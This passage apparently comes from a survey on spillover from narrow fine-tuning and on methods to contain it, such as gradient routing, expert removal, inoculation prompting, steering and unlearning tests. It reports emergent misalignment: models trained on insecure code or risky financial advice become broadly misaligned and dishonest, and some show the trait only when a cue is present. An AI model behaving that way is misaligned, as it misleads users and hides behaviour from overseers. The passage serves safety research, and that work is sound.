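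| Prior activations (Zhang and colleagues) | Scored answers from a model that has already had the training | Which questions get harmful answers | 22–52% of variation |

The percentages are not directly comparable because each measure predicts something different. For someone about to train on a few new facts, the word's probability is the obvious measure to check first, since it takes almost no compute. The KL divergence suits longer training, where an engineer can track it and stop early. Neither measure would have given a clear warning about training on insecure code, which changed what the model seemed willing to do but left most of its abilities intact. For that kind of risk, the closest thing to a low-compute forecast is probably the test that Graham and colleagues tried, which puts a few training examples in the prompt and checks how the answers change.

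### Does scale bring meaning and mechanism together?

Larger models have more dimensions, so their unrelated features can overlap less. Hu and colleagues found that overlaps between facts were closer to zero in larger models. If accidental overlap were the main cause of spillover, unrelatedness should predict independence more reliably as models grow.

The behavioural evidence shows no such trend. In the benchmark, the average shift was 0.217 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.220 in Gemma-3-12B. It fell from 0.236 in Qwen3-8B to 0.197 in Qwen3-32B, but the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the second-largest shift, at 0.306. Sun and colleagues found the same link between surprise and priming in two sizes of PaLM 2. Minder and colleagues found the traces in models with one billion weights and in models with 32 billion.

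Larger models may have fewer accidental links and stronger meaningful ones. A more capable model may represent more clearly the sort of person who gives dangerous advice, and that representation connects medicine with marriage and money. This would fit the insecure-code results, where misalignment was common in GPT-4.1 and rare in GPT-4o-mini, presumably a much smaller model. Spillover would then follow meaning more closely as models grow, but it would be a kind of meaning that comparing topics doesn't capture.

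Even this is uncertain. Ait Hou and Hwa found that sharing a word still produced more overlap than sharing a meaning in a model with 70 billion weights, so superficial links don't simply disappear as models get larger. The models in these comparisons also differ in age, architecture and training data. A cleaner test would be to train one family of models at many sizes on the same narrow data, then test them all on the same distant subjects.

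## Can independence be built in, and how can it be tested?

Ordinary training does not favor keeping unrelated subjects in separate weights. A developer who expects to remove a subject later can try to separate it during training by controlling which text changes which weights.

### Sending a subject to chosen weights

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) did this by masking gradients. For each piece of training text, the developer chooses a mask, a list of numbers that multiply the gradient at certain points in the network. A one lets the gradient through, and a zero blocks it. The network still uses all its parts to make predictions, so the mask limits only which parts learn from that text.

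In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, woodlands or trees. They added extra neurons, sent the updates from the forest stories mainly to those neurons, and deleted them after training. When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this removed the subject from the model more thoroughly than leaving the labelled stories out of the training data.

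The likely reason is an effect they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests, they also help to predict the unlabelled forest stories, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. In another experiment, they sent updates for the word "California" to one dimension of the activations. The words that aligned best with that dimension afterwards also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the mask had applied only to "California". Absorption therefore seems to extend, at least roughly, to words with related meanings.

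The separation also lowered performance on the other stories, in proportion to the amount of text routed. In a larger model with 0.7 billion weights, deleting the neurons reserved for virology raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so those neurons had also been helping the model predict ordinary text. After brief retraining, which included two virology texts, the increases were 0.18 on virology text and 0.03 on web text.

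### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a project from Anthropic's fellowship programme, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. It reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the subject and treats three kinds of text differently:

| Training text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
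| Labelled as the subject | Learn | Do not change |
| Labelled as something else | Switched off | Learn |
| Unlabelled | Learn | Learn |

Switching off the reserved weights on other subjects forces the model to manage without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the text. They expressed each loss of ability as how much less compute an ordinary model would need to perform equally well. The loss was 5% on general subjects such as culture and history, 38% on the neighbouring subjects of medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 99% on biology itself. For comparison, leaving biology articles out of the training data led to a 7% loss on the neighbouring subjects, and leaving out the neighbouring subjects as well raised that loss to 67%.

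These harms shrink as distance in meaning grows, as the weak form of the inference predicts. They also suggest a limit to any such method. Cloud and colleagues note that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it, and they hope only for a better trade-off.

Imperfect labels did little harm in a test with stories in English and Spanish. Shilov and colleagues left 144 million tokens, a fifth of the Spanish text, unlabelled. After they removed the weights set aside for Spanish, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled material had leaked into the other weights. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled, and it fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights.

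The removal was also hard to reverse. Relearning biology took 350 training steps, the same as for a model never trained on articles about biology or its neighbouring subjects. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU took only 50.

However, the Wikipedia model had learned little biology even before the removal, when its penalty on the subject was 85%. The method therefore mostly prevented the model from learning biology, instead of storing that knowledge where it could be removed. With a looser mask, the penalty was only 30% before removal and still 88% afterwards. These models are also tiny by current standards, and the tests measured loss instead of practical abilities.

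### Removable parts for an existing model

Developers usually want to change a model that already exists. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) extends gradient routing to small parts added to a frozen pretrained model. The pretrained models have up to 32 billion weights in supervised fine-tuning and up to 8 billion in reinforcement learning.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead used mixture-of-experts models in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Each layer contains many alternative MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The team added eight experts to every layer, let hazardous text update only these, and let ordinary text update only the original ones. They then removed the new experts and used a light version of RMU to clean up any remaining hazardous knowledge.

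In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 80.8% to 32.4% and on MMLU from 80.1% to 77.2%. The original model had scored 82.4% on MMLU, so the whole procedure lowered its score by 5.2 points. Across three models, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the MMLU questions but 57 to 75% of the loss. Accuracy fell by about 20 points or more in those subjects, compared with 1.2 to 2.8 points in the rest.

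The choice of experts mattered. In the model Intern-S2, before the RMU clean-up, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%. As a control, removing the same number of randomly chosen original experts left it at 78.9%. MMLU was almost the same either way. But 64.3% is still far above guessing, so the final score of 29.6% depended heavily on the clean-up.

Jin and colleagues also report that the removal survives ordinary fine-tuning. The Qwen model's biology score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model unlearned with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. However, they put the removed experts back during fine-tuning and took them out again afterwards. People who download the public model do not have those experts, so this result applies to the developer's own fine-tuning and may not hold for anyone else's.

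### Making features almost perpendicular

Another approach tries to reduce interference between features directly. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, trained an SAE with a penalty on overlap:

loss = reconstruction error + λ Σ (dⱼ · dₖ)²

Here dⱼ and dₖ are the directions of two features, the sum covers pairs of features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They inserted this SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so that all information had to pass through it. They fixed its feature directions and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems.

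Perfect orthogonality is impossible here, because the SAE has 65,536 features and the activations have only 2,304 dimensions. A result called the Welch bound gives the smallest possible average of the squared cosine similarities:

(65,536/2,304 − 1) / 65,535 ≈ 0.00042

The square root is 0.0205, while random directions would give 0.0208. The penalty therefore can't make the typical overlap much smaller than chance would. But it can remove the unusually large overlaps, such as those Gong and colleagues used in their steering experiments.

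To test the effect, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for one first name with the feature for another while the model solved word problems. With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in 74.9% of answers, compared with 62.2% without a penalty, and mathematical accuracy did not change significantly. The evidence for fewer side effects is weaker. The share of the original answer's text that stayed in the same order after the swap rose only from 0.763 to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, and weaker penalties lowered it to 0.746 and 0.730. Results were similarly mixed for how much the swap changed the model's use of its features. The test was also easy in one respect, because a person's name doesn't affect the answer to a mathematics problem.

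Making two features exactly perpendicular guarantees only that moving an activation along one direction doesn't change the reading along the other at that layer. Later layers can still combine the two, and training on one subject can change weights that are also used for the other. Miller and colleagues' formal guarantee also assumes that the output depends linearly on the features. It limits how far a real intervention departs from an ideal one, but even an ideal intervention on one feature can affect two behaviours if both depend on that feature.

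Nor does orthogonality remove hidden relations. When the researchers replaced the feature for "Mike" with one that responds to text about aquariums, the model solved the problem correctly but wrote about Aquaman. (AlphaEdit's projection of edits has a similar limit, since it protects only facts whose keys resemble the sampled ones.)

### Changing what the training data imply

Inoculation prompting targets the hidden relation rather than the geometry. A developer trains the model with a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, then uses the model without that prompt. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, GPT-4.1 was trained on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt was "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, it answered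 in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

The proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. Sun and colleagues found a similar link between how surprising a word is and how far it spreads.

The same method works on emergent misalignment. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced broad misalignment in three settings, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. One setting contained only harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. A control prompt that described a model writing code, without mentioning flaws, did not prevent the misalignment caused by insecure code, so what the prompt says about the model matters. Unlike filtering the data by geometry, this method keeps every training example.

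However, inoculation does not make behaviours fully independent. Asking for Spanish during training also weakened GPT-4.1's tendency to write in capitals, for unknown reasons. Some system prompts could still cause broad misalignment in the inoculated models. One was a short statement about writing code, which had not been used in training. The models may have learned to show the trait only when a cue is present, as some models trained on the classroom version of the insecure-code data did. A developer also has to suspect a trait before they can write a prompt that asks for it.

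### Steering as a repair

If unwanted behaviour has already spread, a developer can try to suppress it while the model runs. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%. They then steered the fine-tuned model towards honesty, using a direction they had found in the original model.

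Both of their methods change only activations that fall below a threshold along this direction. Moving those activations to a fixed target lowered the misaligned rate by 41%, to 24.2%, and reflecting them across the threshold lowered it by 49%, to 20.8%. Neither method came close to removing the misalignment, yet they raised the model's score on a standard honesty test from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively, well above the original model's 56.3%. Dishonesty therefore seems to be only part of the misalignment that the financial training spread.

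The repair can have its own side effects. When Herbster and colleagues steered the original model in the same way, moving activations to the target lowered its MMLU score from 82.2% to 65.8%, because activations on many ordinary questions also fell below the threshold. Reflecting the activations instead lowered the score only to 78.9%.

### Does unlearning change the right weights?

Tests of a model's answers can't show whether unlearning changed the weights that held the target knowledge, and researchers normally don't know which weights those are. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by putting the knowledge in known weights. They divided profiles of invented people into six groups and trained models with one billion and seven billion weights on them, using gradient masks so that training on each group could change only its own randomly chosen 5% of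 the eligible weights. They then tried to remove the knowledge of half of the groups with unlearning methods.

Boglioni and colleagues' precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target groups shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen one from elsewhere. Guessing gives 0.5. On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, even though they used whichever of several measures of editing favoured each method most. A simple method that they supplied with the location of the knowledge scored 0.915.

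The models' answers suggested that the two methods had removed the addresses almost equally well. But SimNPO did more harm to general ability, and more of the addresses it had removed came back after the models were fine-tuned on other people's data. This is some evidence that precise changes are safer and last longer. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, the two methods held up equally well against this fine-tuning, so low precision does not always make the knowledge easier to recover.

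The random placement may also make the test harder than real unlearning, because a model trained without assigned storage locations might group related facts in ways that an unlearning method could find.

### Designing a test for side effects

Suppose that an engineer has made a model forget virology, using short questions that ask for dates, and wants to claim that nothing else changed. The test questions should vary in both subject and form:

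| Distance from virology | Same form as the training questions | Different form |
|---|---|---|
| Near | When did researchers first isolate the measles virus? | Explain how measles spreads. |
| Intermediate | When did surgeons first transplant a kidney? | Explain how kidneys filter blood. |
| Far | When did Parliament repeal the Corn Laws? | Explain what makes a contract binding. |

Losses confined to the top row are tied to the questions' subject, while losses down the middle column are tied to their form. Similar losses in every cell suggest general damage. The engineer should assign questions to rows before seeing any results, based on their distance from every part of the forgotten subject. Three broad bands of distance are enough, because embedding scores can't reliably rank subjects that are all far from the forgotten one. Each cell needs its own result, since an average could hide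 a large loss in one of them.

The engineer should ask every question both alone and in the training context, which might be a system prompt, a chat template or a preceding question about viruses. A behaviour that appears only in this context still counts as spillover if the context is likely to occur in use.

Two comparisons help explain any change. A second copy of the model, given the same amount of training on the same prompts but with harmless answers, shows how much of the change comes from fine-tuning of any kind. A random change of equal size shows how much comes from disturbing the network at all. In steering, that is a random direction applied at the same strength, and in removal it is the deletion of an equal number of randomly chosen parts, as Jin and colleagues did. If the random change harms performance on contract law as much as the real one does, the result isn't evidence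 of a special link between law and virology.

The engineer should also compare activations on ordinary text before and after the change. If the difference contains a readable trace of the training subject, like those Minder and colleagues found, the engineer can use it to choose what to test next.

### How many answers are enough?

Finding no failures is weak evidence when the sample is small. If each answer fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence makes that chance 5%:

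(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives 300 answers without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without a failure. Even then, a model that gives a million answers a day could produce up to 1,000 failures daily. The bound applies to each cell of the table separately, so ruling out 1% in all six cells takes 1,800 answers, and ruling out 0.1% takes 18,000.

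Repeated answers to one question are not fully independent. If the engineer collects 300 answers by asking 30 questions ten times each, and each question either always produces a failure or never does, the sample contains only 30 independent observations. Finding no failures is then still consistent with a failure rate of almost 10% among questions of that kind. A judge that misses half of all failures also doubles the upper bound on the failure rate.

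Measuring a small loss of accuracy takes even more data. If a model scores about 60% before and after a change, and each version is tested on a separate set of questions, a margin of error of one percentage point requires about 18,400 questions in each set. If both versions answer the same questions and only 5% of the questions switch between right and wrong, about 1,900 are enough.

These figures apply only to questions like the ones sampled. To find rare failures sooner, an engineer can also search where they seem most likely, such as among questions whose activations are close to those of the training data. The failure rate in such a search doesn't estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure, so the search can't replace the random sample.
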